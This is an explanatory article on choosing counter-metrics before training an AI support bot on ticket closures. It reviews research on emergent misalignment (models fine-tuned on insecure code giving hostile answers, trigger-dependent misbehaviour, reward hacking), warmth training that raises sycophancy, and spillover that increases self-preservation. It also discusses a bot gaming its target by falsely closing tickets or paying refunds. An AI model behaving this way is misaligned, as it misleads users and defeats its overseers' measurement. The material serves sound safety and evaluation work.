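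Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published the best-known demonstration, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, after first releasing their findings in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. As expected, the model went on to write insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. When a user said they were tired of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

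Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. They count an answer as misaligned if it is harmful or deceptive or expresses hostile views. They asked the model eight selected open-ended questions many times. A second copy of GPT-4o judged each answer for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

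The researchers also trained comparison models to find out what had caused the change. One trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so learning to program was not the cause. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for vulnerabilities, for instance to teach a class, and it did not show the effect either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference lies in the intent the examples imply. Writing a security hole for a student who wants one is harmless, while slipping one into an unsuspecting user's code is malicious, and the model trained on the malicious examples may have learned something more general about the kind of assistant that would do this.

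Developers often test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but this test can miss broad misalignment. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically went on refusing such requests, so a company that tracked only refusals would have seen little change in a model that was recommending contract killing to people who had asked for relationship advice. A model they trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it did not show the same broad misalignment.

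A test can also miss the effect because of how its questions are worded. Betley and colleagues trained some models whose misaligned behaviour appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. In other tests, they asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data. This raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had given no misaligned answers to the plain questions.

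### Replications and weaker models

The effect does not depend on code. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, with that instruction removed from the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mainly when questions were formatted similarly to the training data.

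The paper also reviews work by other groups, in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Another group found misalignment after training models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks. So rewarding a model for gaming one target may both inflate its score on that target and make its behaviour worse elsewhere.

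The effect is weaker in some models. GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions about half the time, but some weaker models almost never did. Even in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open coding model, the rate stayed in single digits. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code produces the effect only in versions built for coding.

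A few bad examples in a company's training data may not be enough to cause the effect. One study in the survey found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure for the effect to appear, and that further training on a small number of harmless examples noticeably reduced it. The support desk's transcripts would have to be very bad to resemble the insecure-code data.

The result surprised researchers in the field, and they still don't know why the effects of training spread in this way. Several groups have found directions in a model's internal activity that correlate with misaligned answers, and suppressing these directions can reduce the misalignment. One group identified a feature that resembles a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. The safety training that developers add after the initial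 training can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had never received such training.

### Questions about the questions

The 20% figure depends on the eight questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most later studies kept this approach, although it can give quite different rates when another judge scores the same answers or the cut-offs change. The approach can also count lost ability as misalignment, since a model that has become worse at medicine will give dangerous advice without any change in its apparent intentions.

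Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, applied the usual grading to models with ordinary training. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on five real datasets covering medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction, and tested it with 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, rather than relying on the eight selected ones. The usual grading found misalignment, but when Hao and Andrews read the answers, many showed something else. The model trained on fiction had answered serious questions in the style of a story, and a model trained to write database queries had replied with queries.

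Hao and Andrews then told the judge what the training data was about and asked it to count only signs of a general change in character. Most of the apparent misalignment disappeared. Traces remained in the models trained on finance and fiction, but only for some types of question. One of the original researchers replied that inflated rates matter more for comparing the strength of the effect across models than for deciding whether it exists.

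For a company, though, the discarded answers may matter as much as the ones that count. In one of them, the model trained on customer support told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. Hao and Andrews set this aside as a lack of knowledge, which makes sense if the question is whether the model has become malicious. If training on support conversations caused the mistake, it is still a side effect, and a dangerous one. (A single answer can't show that, because the original model might have made the same mistake.)

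Domingues and colleagues measured emergent misalignment more carefully. They trained eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause it, and tested eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, and flattery of the user. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data, and tracked general ability separately.

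They report each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse. If r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after it,

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a behaviour that rises from 40% of answers to 70% has a shift of 0.5. Averaged over all the behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.57 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The comparison models showed almost none. Unlike some earlier work, the study found no clear link with model size. The near-zero result may also say more about the training method than about the model, because the method adjusted a smaller part of Qwen3.8-27B than of the others.

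Models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. None of the eight models was a coding version, so this fits the earlier finding about the Llama and Qwen families. But the same models had a shift of 0.18 on discrimination. Models trained on misaligned answers to maths problems also averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, but had a shift of 0.31 on deception. A company that used the original questions as its only counter-metric would have missed both shifts.

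Across all 104 combinations of model and dataset, the rate on the eight questions correlated strongly (0.84) with the average shift across the behaviours, but it is a much worse guide to which behaviour has changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates on the eight questions, and in 68% of these pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A single misalignment score can therefore help detect a general shift, but a low score does not rule out a change in a particular behaviour.

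The study trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models could be chance. It also relied on language models as judges, with only one person checking a sample of their scores. Still, its comparison models and those of Betley and colleagues make it hard to explain emergent misalignment as an accident of wording. There is good evidence that the effect exists, but no single estimate of its size is worth applying to a new model.

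### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Many companies want a chatbot that sounds friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) examined how training a model for warmth affects its accuracy.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or factual content. They checked a sample of the rewritten replies by hand, then fine-tuned five models on the full set, ranging from Llama-8b, with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o. The training made the models' replies warmer, which was its target, according to both an automatic measure and human raters.

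The models' error rates also rose, by an overall average of 7.4 percentage points: 8.6 on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so the overall rise was a relative increase of about 60%.

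Errors became more common when a user sounded vulnerable. The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the message mentioned sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Agreeing with users even when they are wrong is known as *sycophancy*. A test of plain questions would have found part of the problem but understated it for the people perhaps most likely to be harmed.

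Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models gave shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the rise. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, had similar effects in some cases, but they were smaller and less consistent.

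Whether standard benchmarks showed the loss depends on which ones a developer chose. The warm models scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at about the same rate on AdvBench, a common safety test. A developer who relied on these three benchmarks would probably have approved most of the warm models. But the questions that revealed the loss also came from popular benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and MedQA, which tests medical knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unclear which features of a task make the loss appear.

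It is also unclear which mechanism made the warmer models agree more with users. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from their training text to link warmth with agreement, and training for warmth would then spread to agreement. But there is also a trade-off, at least when the user is wrong, because a reply that contradicts someone will usually seem less warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, which might weaken the link, but they have not shown that this works.

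### Measuring spillover across many traits

Warmth and insecure code are individual cases that researchers chose to study, so they do not show how common such effects are. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) were more systematic in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation, risk-taking and caring about the user, one at a time and measured how all the others changed. They tested three models with up to four methods: instructing the model in the prompt to show the trait, giving it eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on 50 example answers, and training it with a reward for showing the trait.

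Optimising one trait normally changed others too. The typical change in an untargeted trait was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted one. This spillover tended to be larger when the targeted trait changed more, so optimisation pressure affects it as well.

Some of the changes were unwelcome. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations, and more punitive. The links between these traits in people would have suggested the opposite. Fine-tuning models to claim that they were sentient increased signs of self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. None of these side effects would be an obvious counter-metric for the trait being trained.

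Much of the change had little to do with the trait the researchers were targeting. They also fine-tuned each model on data meant to teach nothing in particular, and in Qwen3.5-9B this alone moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did. On average, across runs that targeted other traits, the same model showed less care for the user and refused fewer harmful requests. These changes moved it back towards how it behaved before its developers trained it to be an assistant, which suggests that fine-tuning partly undoes that training.

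This matters when a company decides how to respond to a side effect. If the support bot becomes ruder after training on ticket closures, the cause may be the reward for closing tickets, or any fine-tuning might have had the same result. Changing the target would help only in the first case. To find out which it is, the company can train a second copy of the original model on neutral support transcripts and run the same counter-metrics on it, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their cold models.

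Hunter and colleagues also tested ways of predicting spillover. The best predictor of how fine-tuning would change one model was how the same fine-tuning had changed other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual changes (1 would mean a perfect ordering). Two other methods each achieved 0.58. One assumed that a trait would change as it had when the researchers trained for other traits, and the other instructed the model to show the target trait instead of training it to. All three methods used experimental results and did better than Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, which reached only about 0.35 when it had to reason from the test questions without seeing any results.

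However, the experiment has to resemble the real training. The effects of fine-tuning on examples and of training on a reward correlated at only 0.42, even though both aimed at the same traits. If the accounting company tests its bot after fine-tuning it on transcripts and then trains it on ticket closures, the first results will only weakly predict the effects of the later training, so the company should measure the side effects again.

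These figures come from one training run per combination. The researchers relied mainly on one language model to score the answers, though a second model's scores largely matched. Some of the traits overlap by definition, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, so some spillover is unsurprising. The researchers measured only the 24 traits they had thought to include, so they could not detect changes in anything else.

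## Drawing up the list of counter-metrics

The managers of the support desk now know several ways that training a bot on ticket closures could go wrong. Before training starts, they have to decide which outcomes to measure. No single method finds everything worth measuring, so it is sensible to use several, starting with those that take the least effort, and to shorten the list of outcomes only at the end.

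### Two questions about the target

Constable recommends asking two questions about any ambitious target. What shortcuts, hacks or gaming does the company need to guard against? And what might people damage or neglect while pursuing it?

The managers already track repeat contacts, and they find three more counter-metrics by asking what shortcuts the bot might take. Some customers will give up without writing again, so the company can phone a sample of customers a week later and ask whether the problem is solved. The bot may wear down people who want a human, so the managers count how many requests for a human go unmet. It may also hand out refunds to end conversations, so they track refunds per hundred tickets.

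Manheim calls this exercise "pre-gaming" and recommends doing it before adopting a metric. He warns against answering every trick with a rule. Measuring a teacher's classroom hours discourages lesson planning, but if the school then prescribes planning hours too, the teacher can no longer spend the time where it helps most. Similarly, forbidding the bot to give refunds would block the ones customers are owed, while counting refunds still allows them.

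To answer the question about neglect, the managers add two measures of side effects. One is a test of accounting questions that they keep out of training. The other is how long customers wait on the phone, because the company may cut staff as closures rise. They find a less obvious side effect through one of Constable's examples, in which a team that was supposed to help customers use a product began doing the work for them. This raised the team's metric but taught customers to expect free labour. The support bot might likewise solve every bookkeeping problem so readily that customers stop learning the software. The managers write this down, although they don't know how to measure it.

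This takes an hour or two. But the questions are so general that they mostly bring out worries the managers already had, and Constable supports the questions with examples rather than tests.

### Imagining that the launch has failed

In a *premortem*, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, describes the steps. After a briefing on the plan, a facilitator announces a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes. Everyone then silently writes down reasons for up to 20 minutes, so that the most talkative people can't steer the rest. They take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has any left. EFCOG suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

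The accounting company's facilitator might say that it is next spring, and the company has just switched off the bot and apologised to its customers. A tax accountant, invited as the wild card, writes that customers filed wrong sales tax returns on the bot's advice and found out months later from the tax office. The managers therefore have an accountant read a random sample of replies each month and count the errors. A support agent writes that the bot treated reports of stolen accounts as ordinary login trouble.

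People often overstate the evidence for premortems. In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, wrote in 2007 that this kind of hindsight improves the ability to *correctly* identify reasons by 30%. But *The premortem*, an online review of the research, points out that the experimenters never assessed whether the reasons were any good.

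The same review describes a better test, an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Judges who did not know which method a team had used found more risks that were both creative and plausible on the premortem teams' lists. These teams were also better at finding risks that the real project behind the scenario had missed. People drawing up counter-metrics have a similar task, though this is only one experiment, based on a single engineering project.

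The benefit of a premortem may come from thinking hard about failure rather than from pretending it has happened. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, compared premortems with asking people for the worst case. The number of reasons people gave did not differ significantly in an experiment with 72 people, but premortems produced more in another with 82. In both experiments the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a team with enough time could use both.

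Premortems can also point people towards the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports studies with 2,345 people, in which those who imagined their own failure were more likely to blame it on things outside their control, such as bad luck. The participants were mostly predicting sports results or setting health goals, and a company team may behave differently. Still, counter-metrics are for harms that the optimisation itself causes, so the facilitator could ask everyone to write at least one reason that begins "because we rewarded closed tickets".

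EFCOG collected data on the length and results of 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each took about three hours and produced between 11 and 60 risks, 32 on average. A premortem with ten participants would therefore take about 30 hours of staff time. In the projects that later drew up a full risk register, 74% of the 425 risks came from the premortem and the rest from later activity-by-activity reviews. The premortem had the advantage of coming first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed, and EFCOG had no comparison group. The proportion of major risks was about the same in the later reviews as in the premortems, so the premortems missed major risks as well as minor ones.

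### Going through the system in a fixed order

People in a premortem write down whatever occurs to them, whereas safety engineers have methods for working through a whole system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) examines two of these methods for use in machine learning.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team takes each part of the system, lists the ways it could fail, and judges how likely and serious each failure is. The support bot has a search tool that finds help pages, a language model that writes the reply, and a timer that closes inactive tickets. The search tool might return last year's tax rates, and the accountant's monthly check should reveal that error.

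FMEA can miss harms that occur while every part works. Suppose the bot correctly tells a customer to wait three days for a bank to confirm a payment. The customer waits, and after two days without a message the timer closes the ticket, as its designers intended. The problem isn't solved, but a team looking for faulty parts would find none.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is meant for such cases. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), it rests on the observation that many safety problems today come from unsafe interactions between components that function correctly. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

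1. Name the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. For each action, ask whether it could cause a hazard if someone omits it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time.
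4. Work out how each of these unsafe actions could come about.

The method suits a chatbot that can't physically injure anyone, because losses can include fairness or reputation, as *E-LENS* (2025) notes.

The support bot can close a ticket, hand it to a human, give a refund or reset a password. The managers have four questions about each action, so they have sixteen to answer. They might give these answers for handing over a ticket. If the bot fails to hand over a report of a stolen account, the thief keeps access. If it hands over tickets that it could have solved, the phone queue grows. If it waits until the twentieth message to hand over a ticket, the customer may have left. If the ticket returns to the bot before the agent has finished, the customer has to start again.

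When the managers ask the same questions about password resets, they find a harm that nobody mentioned in the premortem. The bot might reset a password for an impostor, and this would count as a quickly closed ticket. The managers can test for this by having staff pose as customers who have forgotten their details.

The managers' own decisions belong in the diagram too. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, found that the analysis can detect sources of harm in a system's development as well as its operation. For instance, if the managers train the bot only on transcripts in which no agent called in the security team, it will have no examples of when to do so.

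STPA takes a lot of work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is well worth the effort for a company of Google's size, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the pilot did not compare STPA with other uses of the same time. Google also found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful diagram.

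According to Google, teams new to STPA often discover that their system lacks adequate feedback. But an analyst can notice a gap in a diagram only if the diagram shows the parts on either side of it. A diagram based on job descriptions would leave out the human agents' habit of telling the engineers about recurring faults, so the managers would not see that the bot was about to end that habit.

### Other people and later dates

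The methods so far rely on what the company's staff and a visiting accountant know. Thomas and Uminsky recommend also involving the people whom a metric will affect. They borrow questions from an ethics toolkit, including which groups the product will affect directly or indirectly, and whose interests the designers have assumed rather than asked about.

*Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) offers some evidence that asking people about harms is worthwhile. The researchers interviewed educators and educational software companies about the harms of language models, then compared the answers with general lists of harms. The two matched on harms in the model's output, such as toxic content and made-up facts. But the interviewees also worried that using the models would leave students learning less and teachers with more work and less autonomy, and the general lists included none of these harms.

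On the support desk, the human agents play the same role as the teachers. An agent might tell the managers that if the bot takes all the easy tickets, she will spend eight hours a day with angry customers who have hard problems. The managers would then add the number of agents who resign to the list of counter-metrics. A handful of interviews takes less effort than a premortem, but the managers still have to think of the right people to interview.

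They should also ask when each harm would show up. Thomas and Uminsky argue that metrics tend to overemphasise the short term because it is easier to measure, and mention that the telecoms company SoftBank used metrics for three time horizons to make them harder to game. The managers sort their counter-metrics by whether they would move within a week, a quarter or a year, and find that nearly all would move within a quarter. So they add the share of customers who cancel within a year.

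### Harms that others have recorded

Some harms have already happened elsewhere. Thomas and Uminsky mention a spreadsheet in which the researcher Victoria Krakovna collects dozens of cases of AI systems gaming their rewards, and the public AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm from systems in use. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. That incident is directly relevant to a support desk, so the managers add promises that contradict company policy to their list.

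The company's own complaints from last year are probably at least as useful. A 2024 article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes how Google asks people writing up an incident what would prevent the whole class of such incidents, not just that one. The same question is useful for someone else's incident, because the same bot error is unlikely to recur in the same words. Reading incident reports takes little effort, but they cover only harms that have already happened and that someone noticed and reported. A slow decline in the quality of tax advice, for example, might never be reported as an incident.

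Catalogues of risks are broader. *LLM Harms* (2025), for instance, covers mistaken diagnoses in health care, bias in criminal justice and discrimination in financial services. These headings are too general to measure, so someone has to turn each into a question about the support desk. Discrimination might mean that the bot solves a smaller share of problems for customers who write in a second language. The average would hide this, so the managers add the gap between these customers and the rest to the list.

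Research on side effects can also suggest counter-metrics. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained for warmth made more mistakes when users were sad or stated a false belief. The managers therefore rewrite half of their accounting questions as messages from customers who are upset or mistaken.

### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest harms in minutes, and it will probably be more thorough if it fills in a form than if it answers an open question. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies STPA in this way. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either describe a danger or explain why there is none. Using models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

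Reading the entries takes the most work. At five minutes each, 183 entries would take a person about 15 hours. Many will be duplicates in different words, which software is bad at detecting. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers.

It is less clear how many real harms these tools find. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself and looked for 29 safety principles in the result. A pair of strong models recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15, so the choice of model seems to matter a lot. But the tool's instructions contained the principles, and the scoring relied on matching words, so this didn't test whether a model can discover a harm by itself. An early result showing a jump to full coverage also disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

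*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on real analyses by engineers and researchers. This suggests that models can save an engineer time. But agreement with an existing analysis can't show whether a model would find what the engineers had missed, which matters most when drawing up counter-metrics.

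Tetteh and colleagues warn that models also invent safety standards and write constraints too vague to test. And models are poor at judging which harms matter. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that large models' ratings of harmful output agreed with one another but not with the ratings of students or experts. A company that asked three models to rank its list could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the ranking was right. It is better to use models to suggest additions to the list and have people decide what to cut.

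In this case the model mostly repeats harms the managers have already listed. Its one new suggestion is to ask customers for a satisfaction rating at the end of each chat.

### What European law asks for

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 9 will require providers to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers will also have to consider foreseeable misuse and update the analysis with what they learn after release. A system that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but a bot that answers questions about accounting software probably would not.

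This duty covers less than the managers' list, since losing subscribers doesn't endanger anyone's health, safety or rights. But it is strict about known risks. If an agent has emailed her manager a warning about stolen accounts, the company can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those that pose "systemic" risks. Developers who sign it agree to list possible systemic risks, using information about incidents and similar models, and to develop scenarios for the ones they identify. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code therefore combines a fixed list of risks with a search for others, much as the managers have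 done.

### Cutting the list

The managers now have fifteen candidates. Constable advises having ideally one to three counter-metrics, and complains that people add anything they would like to track. Each addition costs money and makes a false alarm more likely. Manheim points out that someone also has to work out how each new metric could be gamed.

EFCOG's vote is a quick way to rank the candidates. Everyone puts three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. FMEA teams often use a more formal score, multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Suppose the managers rate a falsely closed ticket 4 for severity and 8 for likelihood, and a mishandled report of a stolen account 9 for severity and 2 for likelihood. The products are 32 and 18, so the false closure seems more important. But customers with unsolved problems soon write again, so the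 managers rate the false closure 3 for difficulty of detection and the mishandled report 9. The scores are then 96 and 162. Including detection makes sense for counter-metrics, which are most useful where the company would otherwise notice nothing. The ratings are still guesses, so it is safer to keep every very severe harm on the list regardless of its score.

Manheim's criteria for a good metric include its cost, how quickly it gives feedback and whether anyone can corrupt it. The managers drop the satisfaction rating. It is cheap and immediate, but the bot could raise it with a friendly tone or an undeserved refund, and customers who gave up halfway would never see the question. Thomas and Uminsky favour a varied set of metrics partly because it is harder to game several at once, but Manheim notes that extra metrics add little if the same trick works on all of them.

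When a severe harm is hard to measure, a team needs a quicker way to check for it. Finding reports of stolen accounts among real tickets would take a week, but staff could write fifty invented reports in an afternoon and send them to the bot. If the bot mishandled one report in ten, the test would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one failure. If the bot mishandled one in fifty, the chance would be only 64%. The test also depends on staff writing the kinds of messages that real victims would.

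The managers then merge the broken promises into the accountant's check, with a colleague who knows company policy reading the same replies. This leaves twelve counter-metrics:

| Counter-metric | Failure it would reveal | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts within seven days | The bot closes tickets without solving them | Shortcuts |
| Share of customers who say by phone a week later that the problem is solved | Customers give up without writing again | Shortcuts |
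| Requests for a human that end without one | The bot wears people down | Shortcuts |
| Refunds per hundred tickets | The bot pays customers to go away | Shortcuts |
| Accuracy on accounting questions kept out of training, half from upset or mistaken customers | Training makes other answers worse, or makes the bot agree with errors | Neglect; published research |
| Waiting time on the phone | People who need a human wait longer | Neglect |
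| Errors and false promises in a monthly sample of replies | Bad advice that customers discover months later | Premortem; incidents |
| Invented reports of stolen accounts that reach the security team | The bot treats theft as login trouble | Premortem; STPA |
| Staff posing as customers who obtain a password reset | The bot lets impostors in | STPA |
| Number of agents who resign | The bot leaves agents only the worst tickets | Affected groups |
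| Gap in solved problems between first- and second-language writers | A good average hides a badly served group | Risk catalogue |
| Cancellations within a year | Slow harm to customers, whatever the cause | Time horizons |

Twelve is far more than Constable recommends, but the managers don't need to check all of them every week. They can track two or three continuously, such as repeat contacts and phone waiting times, and check the others before the launch and after each round of training.

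The table mixes broad measures with specific ones. Cancellations might rise because of an unlisted harm that the specific tests would miss. But they respond slowly and also rise when the company raises its prices. If the bot badly let down 1% of customers and half of those left, cancellations would go up by only half a percentage point. The impostor test could detect one kind of failure before launch, but nothing else. The monthly sample falls between the two, because a careful reader can notice mistakes nobody told them to look for. If the managers had to cut the list further, they should keep at least one measure that can pick up unlisted problems.

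One of the fifteen candidates is missing from the table because the managers never found a way to measure whether customers stopped learning the software. They record this in the launch document as a known but unmeasured risk and name someone to review it in six months.

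## Setting thresholds and deciding whether to launch

Before launching the trained bot, the support desk's managers run an A/B test, in which they send a random half of the customers in the test to the new bot and the rest to the old one, then compare the two groups. They have already agreed to accept a rise in repeat contacts from 10% to no more than 11%. The test covers only a sample of customers, so if the new bot's group has a rate of 10.6%, the true rise could be zero or more than one percentage point. The managers should decide how to treat such a result before they see one.

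An A/B test can't cover everything on the managers' list. Both groups wait in the same phone queue, so if the new bot makes the queue longer, waiting times rise for everyone and comparing the groups doesn't reveal the increase. Agents who resign don't belong to either group, and a test of a few weeks ends long before anyone knows how many customers cancel within a year. For these measures, the managers can only compare the months before and after the launch, which is weaker evidence because other things change too.

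### Two ways to test a counter-metric

An *alarm test* starts by assuming the change is harmless, and raises an alarm only if the new group does worse than chance would plausibly explain. At the usual 5% significance level, a harmless change sets off the alarm 5% of the time.

A *pass-only test*, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, presumes that the change is harmful and passes it only if the data rule out a worsening as large as the threshold. With a threshold of one point and a 5% significance level, a bot that raised repeat contacts by exactly one point would pass 5% of the time.

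The choice matters most when there is little data, because an alarm test can then miss harm and a pass-only test can block good changes. Suppose each group has 1,000 customers and the new bot raises repeat contacts from 10% to 12%, twice the allowed rise. An alarm test would detect the harm only about 40% of the time, while a pass-only test would pass the bot less than 1% of the time. However, the pass-only test would also pass a completely harmless bot only 18% of the time.

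The two tests can still give conflicting results with more data. The table shows four possible results for repeat contacts, each with a 90% confidence interval (the range of true rises that fit the data, leaving 5% on each side).

| Customers per group | Measured rise (points) | Plausible range | Alarm test | Pass-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Silent | Passes |
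| 11,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Alarm | Fails |
| 11,000 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.3 | Silent | Fails |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Alarm | Passes |

The first two results are easy to act on. The third is inconclusive, and a team that used only an alarm test could easily mistake it for good news. In the fourth, the bot has almost certainly made things worse, but by less than the managers said they would accept, so they should launch if they meant what they said.

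### How many customers a test needs

The number of customers depends on the *power* the managers want. For a pass-only test, this is the chance that a harmless change passes, and for an alarm test, it is the chance of detecting a harm of a given size. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates expected in the two groups, and d is the difference the test must rule out or detect. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power or 2.054 for 98%.

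If 10% of customers usually write again, the managers need about 11,000 customers per group to rule out a one-point rise with 80% power, and about 25,000 with 98% power. If 20% do, the managers need about 20,000 and 44,000, because a rate of 20% varies more from sample to sample. Halving the threshold to half a point quadruples all these numbers.

Detecting rare harms takes far more customers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 loses an account to a thief and the new bot doubles that rate. An alarm test with 80% power would need about 185,000 customers per group to detect the change, and even then the managers would be comparing about 19 cases with 37. If 100,000 customers contact the desk each month, the test would take nearly four months, during which the bot would go on harming people. Testing the bot on invented reports of stolen accounts, as the managers plan to do, makes more sense.

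### Several counter-metrics at once

Every extra alarm test adds a chance of a false alarm. If 20 counter-metrics are independent, each test has a 5% false alarm rate, and the change harms none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Managers who often see false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then uses a level of 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%. But this makes real harm harder to detect. With 11,000 customers per group, the chance of noticing a one-point rise in repeat contacts drops from 78% to 35%. The correction is therefore a poor choice if the main risk with a guardrail metric is missing a real regression, as Spotify advises users of its experimentation software.

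Pass-only tests have the opposite problem. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The managers would reject about nine in ten good bots, and might then be tempted to loosen the thresholds or drop some tests.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, work out what to correct in this case. The significance level can stay at 5% however many pass-only tests there are. A harmful change has to pass every test, including the one for the outcome it harms, so adding tests can't make it more likely to get through. The power is what needs correcting. If the company is willing to reject a good change with probability β, and there are G guardrail metrics as well as the target, each test should have a power of

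1 − β/(G + 1)

With β at 20% and ten guardrail metrics, this is about 98%. That requires 2.2 times as many customers as 80% would, so the managers would need 25,000 per group rather than 11,000. The formula holds however the metrics are related. If they tend to move together, fewer customers would be enough, but a company rarely knows in advance whether they do.

### What Spotify, Microsoft and Airbnb do

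Spotify uses both kinds of test. According to Schultzberg and his co-authors, its full rule recommends a change only if

1. at least one metric that the team wanted to improve has significantly improved
2. every guardrail metric passes its pass-only test
3. no metric of any kind has significantly worsened
4. no check on the experiment itself has failed.

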